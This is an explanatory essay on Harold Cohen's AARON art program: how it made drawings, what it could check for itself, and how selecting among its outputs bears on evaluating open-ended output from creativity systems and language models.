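# Harold Cohen's AARON and the Evaluation of Open-Ended AI Output

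## Harold Cohen, AARON and the problem of judging open-ended output

AARON is a computer program that makes original pictures. Harold Cohen (1928–2016), a British painter who moved to California in 1968, wrote it in the 1970s and kept rewriting it until he died. The program drew abstract shapes, then people and plants, and later coloured its own images, all without anyone steering the individual picture. Cohen would often leave it running overnight and look at the results in the morning. He judged them by eye before going back to the code, and never had a test that could sort better pictures from worse ones.

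Developers of current AI systems face a similar problem. A language model can answer one request with a hundred different essays, designs or research plans, many of them acceptable, and there is no list of correct answers to grade them against. Cohen's work on AARON is an unusually long record of one person judging a program's output and changing the program in response.

### From painting to programming

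Cohen trained at the Slade School of Fine Art in London. Garcia (2016), in *Harold Cohen and AARON*, places him in the generation of David Hockney and Bridget Riley and says he had gallery shows in London, New York and Toronto by the mid-1960s. In 1966 he represented Britain at the Venice Biennale, one of the main international exhibitions of contemporary art.

Cohen had the idea behind AARON before he first encountered a computer. In *Forty-Five Years Later…* (2007), he recalled worrying in his thirties that his painting relied too heavily on his ability to invent new shapes, and that the ability might not last. He wondered whether he could write rules by which a painting would more or less paint itself. For some of the Venice pictures, he spattered paint onto the canvas, treated the spatter as terrain, and applied rules for how a line would move through it, much as gravity determines how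 water flows over rough ground. Cohen still painted by hand, but he now made the decisions beforehand, when he set the rules, rather than while painting.

Cohen later thought the original worry was mistaken. In his 2010 Orcas Center talk *Driving the Creative Machine*, he said that one could go on inventing for fifty years, and that he had done so. When he programmed, he was still inventing, but at the higher level of rules rather than shapes.

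In 1968 Cohen took a one-year visiting post at the University of California, San Diego, and stayed until he retired in 1994. Within days of his arrival, a graduate student, Jef Raskin, offered to teach him programming. An operator fed programs into the university's mainframe on punched cards, and a missing semicolon could delay him by hours or days. Cohen nevertheless found programming absorbing, and it let him state his rules unambiguously. According to his Dignity Memorial obituary, he was exhibiting computer-generated art at a computing conference by 1971 and showed a drawing machine at the Los Angeles County Museum the following year. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, then invited him to Stanford University's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Cohen spent two years there, from 1973 to 1975 according to the Whitney Museum's *Harold Cohen* (2024).

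### AARON from the 1970s to 2016

Accounts differ on when AARON began. Cohen (1988), in *How to Draw Three People in a Botanical Garden*, dated the program to "around 1973", while Cohen (1995), in *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, wrote only of the mid-seventies. According to the Whitney Museum, he conceived the software in San Diego in the late 1960s and named it in the early 1970s. The Digital Art Museum's *Harold Cohen* page says it began at Stanford in 1973, and the University of California's *In Memoriam Harold Cohen* also places its start at Stanford. The accounts differ partly over what counts as AARON, since Cohen was writing picture-making programs at San Diego before he went to Stanford. Around 1973 is the earliest date Cohen himself gave in print, and it fits most of the other accounts.

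| Period | What AARON produced | What Cohen did himself |
|---|---|---|
| About 1973 to 1985 | Abstract line drawings; from 1980 the shapes looked more like solid things | Coloured some drawings by hand and enlarged others into paintings and murals |
| 1985 to 1992 | Line drawings of people and plants | Coloured drawings and painted canvases from them |
| 1992 to 1995 | Figures in colours that the program chose, on a screen | Painted canvases from photographs of the screen |
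| 1995 | Figures that a robot arm painted at the Computer Museum in Boston | Picked each day's picture |
| 2000s | Colour images that moved from figures towards abstraction | Picked images and printed them on a large-format printer |
| 2010 to 2016 | Drawings and underpaintings | Coloured them, with a brush and later with his fingers on a touch screen |

These phases were less distinct than they look in a table. In 1980 Cohen changed how AARON built a closed shape, so that the program first laid down a core figure, a hidden set of points and lines, and then drew an outline around it. Animals appeared briefly, but Cohen dropped them because he thought they were irrelevant to his research. AARON began drawing people in 1985, when Cohen described the Statue of Liberty in enough detail for the program to draw it for an exhibition. A 2001 version in the Whitney's collection still shows a person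 beside a small table with flowers.

Cohen gave conflicting dates for AARON's breakthrough in colour. In a text he finished in October 1994, he wrote that AARON was a "modestly able colorist" on the screen by the end of 1992. In the Orcas Center talk, he placed the breakthrough in the mid-1980s and linked it to IBM's chess computer beating Garry Kasparov, which happened in 1997. The earlier account deserves more trust because he wrote it within two years of the event. But it also contains a dating error, since Cohen remembered writing the botanical garden paper in 1985 and that paper reproduces an AARON drawing from 1987. Most of what we know about AARON's development comes from Cohen, who remembered the order of events better than the years in which they happened.

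Cohen used the painting machine only briefly. It was almost eight feet long, mixed its own paints and applied them with a range of brushes. During the Boston exhibition it made one original colour painting a day, according to the Computer History Museum's *Into the Archives* (2017). Cohen had wanted the program's pictures to be made without his intervention, but in *The Art of Self-Assembly*, Cohen (2009) recalled that the audience loved watching a robot wash out its own cups and was "largely indifferent to the images it was making". He then retired the machine and bought a printer.

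### What Cohen meant by autonomy

Cohen preferred to describe his goal as autonomy. He said he would not have known how to start making a program creative, but that the path to autonomy was clear. It meant handing the program "a steadily increasing range of responsibility for the decisions" that lead to a work of art. The right-hand column of the table roughly tracks that handover. In the 1970s the program decided where the lines went and Cohen decided the colours. By the mid-1990s the program decided the colours too. In 2009 he wrote a version that assembled its own shapes from small cells, so he no longer had to write a separate procedure for each family of forms.

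Cohen at first thought of the computer as a convenience that would carry out his rules for him. He saw defining the rules as the important work, and thought it hardly mattered who executed them. His work on colour changed his understanding of the goal. He came to think that the rules were the program, and began to ask what, and how much, it could do for itself. In the late 1970s he had joked that he would be the first artist to show new pictures after his own death. Looking back in 2007, he thought the joke had served as a manifesto.

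Throughout, Cohen himself chose among the finished pictures and decided how to change the program. In 2007 he could start AARON at bedtime and find a hundred new images in the morning, all of them good by his account and some much better than good, but AARON could not select which to print. Nor could it change its own program. "I can change the rules. AARON can't. It IS the rules," he wrote in a 2005 email quoted in *Harold Cohen and AARON* by Louise Sundararajan (2021), a psychologist who corresponded with him for years. For that reason he called AARON a remarkable artist's assistant but declined to call it an artist. Autonomy in Cohen's sense therefore covered making a picture, but not judging it or learning from the judgement.

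In 2009 Cohen seemed to reach his goal of autonomy with a version of AARON that needed nothing from him in colour, form or composition. It followed simple local rules, had no store of knowledge about the world and, as Cohen described it, made no decisions about how to proceed. He called it "absolutely autonomous" but admitted in the same talk that this was not at all what he had understood by the word. This was a problem for the idea that autonomy is measured by how many decisions a program takes over, since a program that makes none should then score lowest.

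The success also made him unhappy. He felt that his dialogue with the program, which he considered the source of anything creative in the work, had ended abruptly. In mid-2010 he picked up a paintbrush again and began working over AARON's images by hand. In 2011 he told an interviewer that he no longer thought much about the program's autonomy and saw it as a collaborator. He also expected it to end when he did, because nobody else would want to take over his half of the work. He was roughly right. Shortly after his death in April 2016, Sundararajan reports, the studio system failed to recover from a power cut during a thunderstorm. Copies still run in museums, but no one develops them as Cohen did.

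### An "expert's system"

The laboratory Cohen joined at Stanford was a centre for research on expert systems. An expert system is a program that holds a human specialist's knowledge, usually as a long list of if-then rules, so that people without that knowledge can use it. A medical one might link symptoms and test results to likely infections. Building one normally takes two people, the specialist and a "knowledge engineer" who questions the specialist and turns the answers into code.

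AARON resembled an expert system, and in 1988 Cohen suggested that it might be the oldest one in continuous operation. But he thought "expert's system" described it better, because he was both the specialist and the knowledge engineer, and because he was not packaging his knowledge for other people to use. He used the program to learn more about drawing. He wrote down what he thought an artist needed to know, saw what the program produced, and revised his ideas along with the code. Cohen was already using the phrase in 1985, the year his *Bibliography* gives for a talk in Tokyo called "Expert Systems and Experts' Systems."

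Cohen argued that dividing the work between a specialist and a programmer was a fundamental limitation of expert systems, and he did not believe that a system built that way would produce objects of high artistic value in the foreseeable future. He reasoned that a drawing combines knowledge of the world with knowledge of how to represent it, so a person who has only one of the two cannot write the program. He added that if someone else wrote a similar program, he would expect it to have a different aesthetic. His evidence is his own case. The 1988 paper describes no program by a painter and a programmer working as a pair, so it cannot show that such a pair would have done worse. It does show that with AARON the same man knew the field, judged the pictures and changed the code.

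### Work without an answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. For example, a benchmark might have five hundred exam questions with stored answers, and a system's score is the share it gets right. This works well when someone can write down the correct result in advance.

Output is open-ended when many different results can be good and there is no answer key. AARON's garden scenes are an example. Cohen observed that a drawing of three people standing in the open is no better or worse composed than one of five people half hidden among the leaves. Some features of such drawings can still be checked. In the program's first attempts at figures, people too often stood on each other's feet, a fault that anyone could have counted and that Cohen fixed. But counting this fault could not help him choose between drawings that didn't have it, which was the choice he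 had to make.

Cohen relied on expert judgement to decide which of the images AARON made overnight deserved printing. Such judgement is an assessment by someone skilled in the field that does not reduce to a written scoring rule. An experienced editor uses the same kind of judgement to choose between two competent articles. The editor can give some reasons for the choice, but not enough for a stranger to apply them and reach the same verdict every time.

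Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the strongest model behind ChatGPT. Benchmarks measure part of what these models do, but they are much less useful for judging a legal strategy, a short story or a proposal for an experiment. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better at such work has to rely on somebody's judgement.

Cohen's long practice of judging AARON may or may not tell us anything about judging frontier models, but the routines are similar. In both, a program produces more than a person can comfortably look at, a skilled person decides what is good, and someone then alters the program. AARON made over 7,000 different drawings at the 1985 World's Fair in Tsukuba, according to the University of California.

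AARON also differs greatly from a frontier model. Cohen wrote AARON's rules himself, about 14,000 lines of code by 1988, while a frontier model's behaviour comes mostly from training on enormous quantities of data. AARON could not take instructions, so its pictures could not be judged by whether they matched a user's request, and the program had to meet only Cohen's standards. A frontier model answers requests from millions of people, in fields where a confident error can hurt someone, and the people who rate its answers are often not the people who train it.

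A single yes or no is unlikely to be the right answer, because generating many candidates, choosing among them, revising the program and trying to automate the judging are separate activities, and one may carry over where another does not. Cohen got further with the first three than with the last. In 2010, AARON was handling colour, form and composition without him, but he thought he still had to work out how it could assess its own work.

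## How AARON made a drawing and what it could check for itself

While making a drawing, AARON constantly checked whether a patch of paper was free, whether a line was about to run into an existing shape and, in later versions, whether an arm should cover the body behind it. None of these checks measured whether the picture was good. Following one drawing from start to finish helps show why.

This section uses the example of a garden scene with people, of the kind AARON was making in 1987. Cohen's 1988 paper explains how the program built these scenes. Each one took about an hour to process on the computer he was then using.

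### From a list of ingredients to an outline

AARON began by picking a pictorial class, a short description of a kind of picture. The class listed the elements the drawing could contain and the order in which to draw them, from front to back. AARON had no eraser, so it had to draw whatever stood nearest the viewer first, then stop later lines where they met it.

The classes were loosely defined. One might specify "some" people and "some" plants, where "some" could mean any number from zero to four. Two such entries allow 25 combinations of numbers, before the program has settled sizes, poses or positions.

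Next, the program expanded the class into a tree of parts. The entry for people branched into individual figures, and each figure into a head, a torso, two arms and two legs. A plant branched into a trunk, limbs and clusters of leaves. Small procedures at the bottom of the tree each produced one kind of element. One made only hands, to specifications worked out by the rest of the program.

AARON expanded this tree depth-first, following each branch to its end before starting the next, so it did not work out in advance what the class would require later. If a later entry no longer suited the drawing, the program could override the class. For instance, a crowded foreground might leave no room to draw another tree.

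AARON put each thing where there was space for it, which Cohen considered the simplest rule of composition. The program also kept a floor plan of the imagined garden. After finding room for a figure on the page, it calculated where the figure would be standing on the ground, adjusted that position if necessary, and converted the result back into a place on the page. This step stopped people from standing on each other's feet. Cohen used perspective only to decide where the feet or the base of an object would fall and how tall the object would look.

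To put a body in that place, AARON used information that Cohen had divided into five levels. The first was a list of body parts. The second was a table of typical dimensions, which the program could vary to give someone a large head or long arms. The third covered where the joints are, and the fourth covered how far each can bend. The fifth covered how people balance and gesture, because a random set of permitted joint angles does not make a believable pose.

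AARON drew plants in a similar way. It generated them all with one small set of procedures that varied the branching, limb thickness, leaf clustering and overall size, and it stored no descriptions of particular species. The results ranged from something like a daisy to something like an oak.

AARON drew a person in three stages, and only the last left visible lines. It first built a stick figure, which fixed the pose. It then thickened the sticks into a fuller framework called the core figure, so that the single line between the hips, for example, became a rough pelvis. The core figure's lines gave the body enough bulk to look plausible from different angles, but they did not represent its surface. Finally, the program traced an outline around each part of the core figure, starting with the part nearest the viewer.

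AARON traced the outline using a cell matrix, a grid of small cells covering the whole picture. It marked the cells that the core figure's lines passed through, then steered a new line around them with a procedure much like one for solving a maze. Once the outline closed, the program marked every cell inside it that didn't already belong to an earlier form. In his 1994 paper, Cohen explained that these marks were small whole numbers that distinguished one part from another. Only unmarked cells remained available for more drawing.

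The matrix also handled overlaps. If a bush stood in front of someone's leg, AARON drew the bush first and marked its cells as occupied. When the program later outlined the leg, the line stopped at the edge of the bush and could resume on the other side.

### Feedback mode

Cohen said that AARON drew in "feedback mode", meaning that it made each decision by comparing its goals with what it had already done. Cohen's *What is an Image?* (1979) describes how this worked at several levels in an earlier version of the program.

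Some of AARON's rules applied to the whole picture. Under one rule, AARON would make its next figure a closed shape if the previous figure was open, it had already drawn a certain number of figures, enough of those were open, and enough free space remained. All four conditions are facts about the drawing so far.

Individual figures also depended on their surroundings. One part of the program planned the figures and another kept track of space. If the planning part called for something inside an existing shape, the other part could reject it because the available space was too small or the wrong shape. AARON could also change a figure halfway through if it was about to collide with a neighbour.

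Cohen compared drawing a single line to driving a car off a main road into a narrow driveway. The driver steers, looks and corrects rather than calculating the whole path beforehand. AARON set up an imaginary signpost some way ahead, turned the line towards it, and usually replaced it with another before the line arrived. In the garden drawings, AARON placed the signposts around the marked cells of the core figure. For a hand, it put them close to the core and close together, which produced a careful line. For a thigh, it spaced them farther apart.

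A fragment of early code shows the steering in more detail. In 2023 Cohen's studio manager, Tom Machnik, found it on a strip of teletype paper in an old notebook. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist and Harold Cohen's son, rewrote it in a modern programming language and worked out how it drew a line between two points. The program built the line from short segments of equal length. Before drawing each segment, it found the direction to the destination and turned away from it by a random angle within a wedge. A large deviation did not matter while the destination was far off, because there was still time to correct it. Closer in, the program narrowed the wedge to bring the line back on course. The random turns make the line wobble and recover, as a hand-drawn line does, instead of running perfectly straight.

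Paul Cohen pointed out that this kind of feedback responds to randomness the program itself has injected, not to the state of the image. This qualifies Harold Cohen's statement that AARON made all its decisions, down to the construction of a single line, in relation to what it had done already. For the basic line routine, "what it had done already" could mean only its last random deviation. The rest of the program did consult the record of the picture when it chose where lines should go, so the statement holds better for figures and composition.

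A hand-drawn look is poor evidence that AARON was assessing its picture. Harold Cohen acknowledged in 1979 that he had AARON simulate freehand drawing mainly to sustain an illusion for the viewer.

### Random choices within limits

AARON chose at random when it had no clear basis for choosing one option over another. It had little basis at the start of a drawing and more as the page filled up, because each new form restricted what could go next to it.

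Cohen called a choice "random" if nobody could predict it from the choices before it. AARON always chose from a narrow set of options, often with fixed odds. In the 1979 version, a closed loop had two sides 50% of the time and three sides 32% of the time. Its proportions fell between 1:4 and 1:6 half the time, and between 3:4 and 7:8 12% of the time. The state of the drawing could also change the upper and lower limits of a range before AARON picked a value from it.

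When Cohen added a new decision to the program, he usually began with wide limits and gradually narrowed them. He suspected that human artists also narrow their options until all of those left are equally acceptable, and then pick freely. If the limits are right, the program doesn't need to compare the options, since none of them is bad. Cohen had to find the right limits himself, and in setting them beforehand he supplied much of the judgement that AARON lacked while drawing.

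This combination of fixed procedures and random choices let AARON make endless pictures. In *How to Make a Drawing*, Cohen (1982) said the program could use the same stored class a thousand times without repeating a drawing. The drawings still looked related because they shared the same parts, the same ranges and the same way of making a line. Cohen expected them to differ about as much as one artist's drawings do over a short period.

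The 1988 program could draw rounded and long forms, such as heads and limbs, but not a box. People recognise a box partly by the edges inside its outline, and AARON's method produced only outlines around a core. It could have run for years without drawing a box by chance. In a 1976 essay quoted in Right Click Save, an online magazine about digital art, Cohen wrote that the program "plays the legal moves in the current game". To get a new kind of picture, he had to change the program's rules.

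### Working out which part is in front

The people in the 1987 garden scenes were like cardboard cut-outs standing in a three-dimensional space. AARON could put one person in front of another, but it could not place a person's arm across their own body. In 1988 Cohen began using a new version with three-dimensional figures. He measured points on large medical illustrations of the skeleton and gave each point three coordinates. The program posed the figure, set a viewpoint in front of it, and projected the points onto a picture plane.

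AARON then had to decide which parts to draw first. Computer graphics already had standard methods for removing hidden surfaces, but AARON's figures had no surfaces. They were clouds of points inside the body, and AARON had not yet drawn the outline that would hide whatever lay behind it. The order was easy to decide if both ends of one forearm were nearer than both ends of the other. In most other cases, AARON could not work out the order from the points' positions on the picture plane.

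Cohen's solution was an extensive set of rules based on how bodies are put together. Since hands move around more than any other part, he found that the position of the arm settled a great deal. His published example applies to a figure that more or less faces the viewer. AARON concludes that the left arm hides the torso, and draws the arm first, if four conditions hold:

1. The left wrist is nearer the viewer than the left elbow.
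2. The left elbow is nearer than the left shoulder.
3. In the picture, the left wrist is to the right of the left shoulder.
4. In the picture, the left wrist is no higher than the right shoulder.

"Left" here must mean the left side of the picture. When a person faces us, their left arm is on our right, and moving that wrist further right would take it away from the body.

This example of the rule uses invented coordinates. Depth is measured in centimetres from the eye, and the picture plane is at a depth of 100 cm. A point's position in the picture is its sideways and vertical distances from the eye, each multiplied by 100 and divided by its depth. A wrist 5.5 cm to the left of the eye and 44 cm below it, at a depth of 275 cm, lands at (−5.5 × 100/275, −44 × 100/275), or (−2, −16). Both shoulders are at a depth of 300 cm, with the left one at (−7, −5) in the picture and the right one at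 (7, −5).

| Pose | Depth of wrist, elbow and shoulder | Wrist in the picture | Does the rule fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forearm folded across the waist | 275, 285, 300 | (−2, −16) | Yes, all four conditions hold |
| Arm hanging at the side, slightly forward | 280, 292, 300 | (−10, −25) | No, the wrist is to the left of the shoulder |
| Hand behind the back | 320, 312, 300 | (−2, −15) | No, the wrist and elbow are too far back |
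| Hand raised to the chin | 270, 277, 300 | (−3, −4) | No, the wrist is higher than the right shoulder |

In the last pose, the forearm hides part of the upper chest as it reaches toward the chin, but the rule misses this because the wrist is just above the shoulders. Any arm that meets the four conditions is in front of the body, but the program needs further rules to catch other arms that are also in front. Cohen called his example deliberately over-simplified. The full set of rules also had to determine the front-to-back order of the upper arm, forearm and hand, and handle figures that faced sideways.

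Once AARON had the order in which to draw the parts, it used the cell matrix to handle overlaps. It marked the cells the arm occupied and broke off the torso's outline where it reached those cells.

### What the checks left out

AARON could check only what it could work out from its own record of the drawing. Unmarked cells were free space. A line heading for a cell that belonged to something else counted as an overlap. A form was closed if its boundary made an unbroken ring of marked cells, and the coordinates of the joints helped AARON determine which part was in front.

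The program did not need a very precise record to avoid collisions. In 1979 Cohen considered a matrix of 90 by 160 cells good enough. On a drawing sixteen feet wide, each cell would be 1.2 inches wide, and the program could misplace a point by about seven-eighths of an inch, or three times the thickness of the line. By 1994 the matrix was as fine as the workstation's screen, at 1,280 by 1,024 cells, which allowed more exact checks of the same kind.

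AARON had no vision. In a 1995 interview republished by DAM, the Digital Art Museum, Cohen said that the program kept a very complete record of what it was doing but could not see as people do. This hardly limited its ability to check how a drawing was built, because the matrix stored which form each cell belonged to. A program with a camera would have had to work that out from the image. Cohen said the lack of vision made no difference to the program. It had frustrated him in the 1970s, mainly because it made it harder for him to think about the problems he cared about.

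A visitor to one of the early exhibitions decided that AARON came from San Francisco because it had just drawn the city's Twin Peaks. AARON's record of the drawing contained lines and shapes, but nothing to indicate what they might look like to somebody else. Cohen later wrote that he had access to the images, while "AARON has access only to the numbers that produced them".

In 1979 Cohen wrote that AARON could turn out thousands of pretty good drawings but had no "critical judgment" for deciding which were better. A chess program can judge a move by whether it helps to win the game. Cohen thought that art-making generally lacks such a clear goal, so he saw no obvious way to build that judgment into the program.

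By 1988 the program was far more elaborate, but Cohen still described it as "entirely unaware" of principles such as harmony and balance. He argued that, since the drawings were satisfying anyway, we should question whether those principles matter to making art at all.

That conclusion goes too far. Cohen had developed the rules and ranges while looking at what they produced, and in the same paper he assumed that AARON's consistent aesthetic reflected consistent patterns of his own. His sense of balance could have entered the program that way, without any rule about balance. He also suspected that the rule about finding enough space contributed to the drawings' appeal. If so, the rule improved AARON's drawings, though AARON had no way to detect the improvement.

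The Whitney Museum makes a stronger claim in its exhibition text, which refers to feedback inside the system that evaluates the "success" of a composition. This is accurate if success means that a new figure fits the available space. Cohen's papers from 1979, 1988 and 1994 describe no test of whether the finished composition is good.

In 1982 Cohen was working on a successor to the original AARON program, and he planned to give it criteria it could apply to its own drawings. It would compare a drawing with general features of what people see when they look at the world. For example, if a closed form had a short outline for its area, the program would treat it as too simple and search its memory for something to add.

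A program could calculate this. For a given area, a circle has the shortest outline, and a form with folds or branches has a longer one. But Cohen's 1988 account of AARON includes no such step. If the plan had worked, AARON could have detected forms that were too simple by Cohen's standard, but it could not have checked whether the standard was right.

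## Choosing pictures from AARON's output and rating the output as a whole

After AARON ran overnight, Cohen had to choose which of about a hundred images to print, and he thought all of them were good. *Exploring the Code of Creativity*, a profile of Cohen by the software company Franz Inc., raises the question of why a program that could make such images could not also pick the best ones, but does not answer it. Cohen was practising selection, since he kept some outputs and discarded the rest without changing the program.

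In 2009 Cohen described choosing a dozen of the hundreds of images AARON had made and hanging them in a gallery. Most viewers found it hard to grasp that the program was responsible for what they saw, and credited him with the creativity. He thought the credit was difficult to assign, since he was usually asleep while AARON worked. But because he had chosen the twelve pictures, visitors who admired the show were admiring his selection as well as AARON's drawing, and they couldn't separate the two by looking only at the pictures on display.

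### What selection does to the evidence

A simple calculation shows how much difference choosing can make. Suppose the quality of AARON's pictures followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, with most pictures near the average and only a few very good or very bad. Nobody has measured this. About two-thirds of the pictures would lie within one standard deviation of the average, and the best of 100 would lie, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above it. A visitor who saw only that picture would see something better than about 99% of what the program makes.

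That figure assumes a judge who always spots the best picture. Most judges' scores track quality only partly. Correlation measures how closely, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The top scorer out of 100 pictures will score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.5, its expected quality is only half as far above average, or about 1.25 standard deviations.

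| Pictures to choose from | Expected gain with a perfect judge | Expected gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The weaker judge needs nearly 600 pictures to do as well as a perfect judge with ten. Producing more pictures helps, but each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so improving the judge eventually helps more than speeding up the program.

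The idea of "true quality" fits AARON's pictures awkwardly, because they had to satisfy only Cohen. If a good picture was one that Cohen liked, his scores matched quality almost perfectly, apart from changes of mood. The lower correlation matters more when someone chooses on behalf of other people, who may disagree with one another. An AI company's staff do this when they decide which of a model's answers to show the public.

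Selection can also hide a high failure rate. If a program makes only one picture worth printing in every 20, the chance that a night's 100 pictures include at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Filling a gallery with a dozen would take about 240 pictures, which is well within the "hundreds" that Cohen mentioned. We would therefore expect a wall of twelve fine pictures whether AARON nearly always succeeded, as Cohen said it did, or failed 19 times out of 20.

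### Best output and usual output

A gallery therefore shows a system's best output. A model demonstration does the same if the developer ran the model many times and published the most impressive result. Learning what the system usually does requires looking at unselected outputs.

An installation of AARON at the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh came closer to that. From 2009 the program was to run continuously on a huge monitor for ten years, adding new material in the foreground and deleting the oldest from the background. Each cycle took about five minutes and produced a substantially new image, or about a million images over the ten years. Visitors saw whatever happened to be on the screen. But the installation did not store the images, so nobody could later rate a random sample of them.

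The best output matters most when the person choosing can look through the rest with little effort and judge them well. Cohen could reject a weak picture after little more than a glance. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and acts on the first answer gets the model's usual output, and the developer's best example is a poor guide to how good that will be. The developer could instead publish 20 answers drawn at random, although a sample that small could easily miss a rare failure. If it publishes the best one, it should at least say how many it discarded.

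### Rating the whole set

Choosing the best pictures one at a time did not solve the problem of repetition across AARON's output. In the same 2009 talk, Cohen said he kept going back to how AARON generated its shapes, usually when he got bored with seeing the same generators at work "over and over again". These generators were the procedures he had written for each family of forms, and he added that possibly nobody else could recognise them. A gallery visitor looking at twelve pictures could find them all fresh, because the repetition was visible only to someone who knew a great many of AARON's pictures.

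Cohen did not think sheer volume was a sign of creativity either. If it were, he said, he would have to claim that AARON was the most creative system in history.

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, proposed measuring a program's output as a set. Graeme Ritchie, a computer scientist at the University of Aberdeen, wanted to judge programs as we usually judge people, by what they produce and without looking at their inner workings. He used three ideas:

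- **Typicality** is how far an item is an example of the intended kind of thing. Is this text a poem at all?
- **Quality** is how good an example it is.
- **Novelty** is how far it differs from existing examples.

Human judges would normally score each item from 0 to 1 for typicality and separately for quality. Ritchie inferred an item's novelty, which the judges did not score, partly from low typicality and partly from whether the item was already in the "inspiring set", the existing works that guided the making of the program. His 18 criteria are averages and proportions calculated from this information.

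Here is a small example with invented scores for ten garden drawings.

| Drawing | Typicality | Quality | Already in the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | No |
| 4 and 5 | 0.8 each | 0.5 each | No |
| 6 and 7 | 0.7 each | 0.4 each | No |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |

A drawing counts as good if its quality is at least 0.7, and as untypical if its typicality is 0.3 or less. Drawing 8 is interesting because the judges admired it even though it looks little like the usual garden scene. Drawings 9 and 10 are just as untypical but bad. Because untypical output can be good or bad, Ritchie combined novelty with quality in several of his criteria.

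Now suppose the programmer throws away the six weaker drawings and submits only the four good ones.

| Measure | All ten drawings | The four good drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Average typicality | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Average quality | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Share that are good | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Share that are both good and untypical | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Share not already in the inspiring set | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The program is the same in both columns, and most of its scores rose because someone filtered its output before scoring it. Anyone applying these criteria to AARON would have to say whether they were rating all hundred images it made in a night or only the dozen chosen for display.

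The results also depend on the choice of thresholds. Ritchie reports a test by Pablo Gervás, who applied the criteria to 168 stanzas from WASP, his program for writing Spanish verse. Volunteers' ratings averaged 0.71 for typicality and 0.47 for quality. When the threshold for a good stanza was 0.7, 24% of the stanzas passed, compared with 68% when it was 0.3. Ritchie suggested basing thresholds on how judges rate comparable human work. He also complained that people had been treating his list, which originally had 14 criteria, as a fixed checklist, when he had meant it as a repertoire to choose from.

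In an earlier paper, Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) argued that such measures are more useful for designing a program than for judging an established one. They cited AARON to show why such judgments are difficult, since many people called it creative and its author did not. They thought that if a new version of a program scores better than the previous one on some agreed measures, its author has probably made progress. This more modest use suits the criteria better, because a programmer can keep the judges and thresholds the same from one version to the next.

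Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* challenges the criteria with an imaginary program called RASTER. The program randomly fills a 450-by-350-pixel grid with black and white dots and compares the result with a random picture from the web. Unless the two almost match, it discards its picture and starts again. Every picture RASTER releases is recognisable as a scene, which is all that Ventura's task required. Only three of the 18 criteria meaningfully apply here, and RASTER passes all three.

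Dan Ventura, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, did not accept that RASTER was creative. He suggested a nineteenth criterion, the number of works released divided by the total number released and discarded. RASTER would score almost zero. By the same measure, a human artist who hangs 12 pictures out of 240 and discards the rest scores 0.05. The ratio is easy to report, and gallery visitors can't work it out from the pictures on display.

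But none of this would have detected the sameness that bored Cohen. Suppose all ten garden drawings showed the same three people under the same tree, each time moved slightly to one side. If the judges gave each drawing the same scores as before, every number in the example would stay the same. Ritchie saw this gap. His criteria detect exact copies of works in the inspiring set, but they ignore near-copies and do not measure whether the outputs resemble each other. He suggested adding a measure of the distance between items, but left open whether a program that explores one small area is less creative than one that ranges widely.

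### Sameness in the output of language models

Researchers have recently tried to measure this kind of repetition in language models. Ordinary users have trouble noticing it because each sees only a few of the answers a model gives to similar requests.

The best-known attempt is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, sampling 50 answers per request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For 79% of the sets of 50 answers, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71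 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers from their whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2, but they described this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. So the answers are more alike than the shared request explains, but much less alike than the raw scores suggest.

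Reading the answers for content gives a clearer result. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the answers they re-examined from 43 of the original study's models. This doesn't show that models are less varied than people, because "time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

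In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted different answers instead of averaging similarities. They treated two answers as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names did not count as different. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled by hand, then used it to group the ten answers that each of 20 models gave to each of 1,100 prompts. On 100 further pairs, the classifier matched the human labels 79% or 71% of the time (the paper gives both figures), so the counts are approximate.

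GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Smaller models often varied more. The very small Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, while the far larger Llama 3.1 405B averaged 3.20. But the small model scored lower on a combined measure of variety and quality, at 2.81 against 3.39. A model that often answers badly can easily produce varied answers, much as drawings 9 and 10 were untypical but not good.

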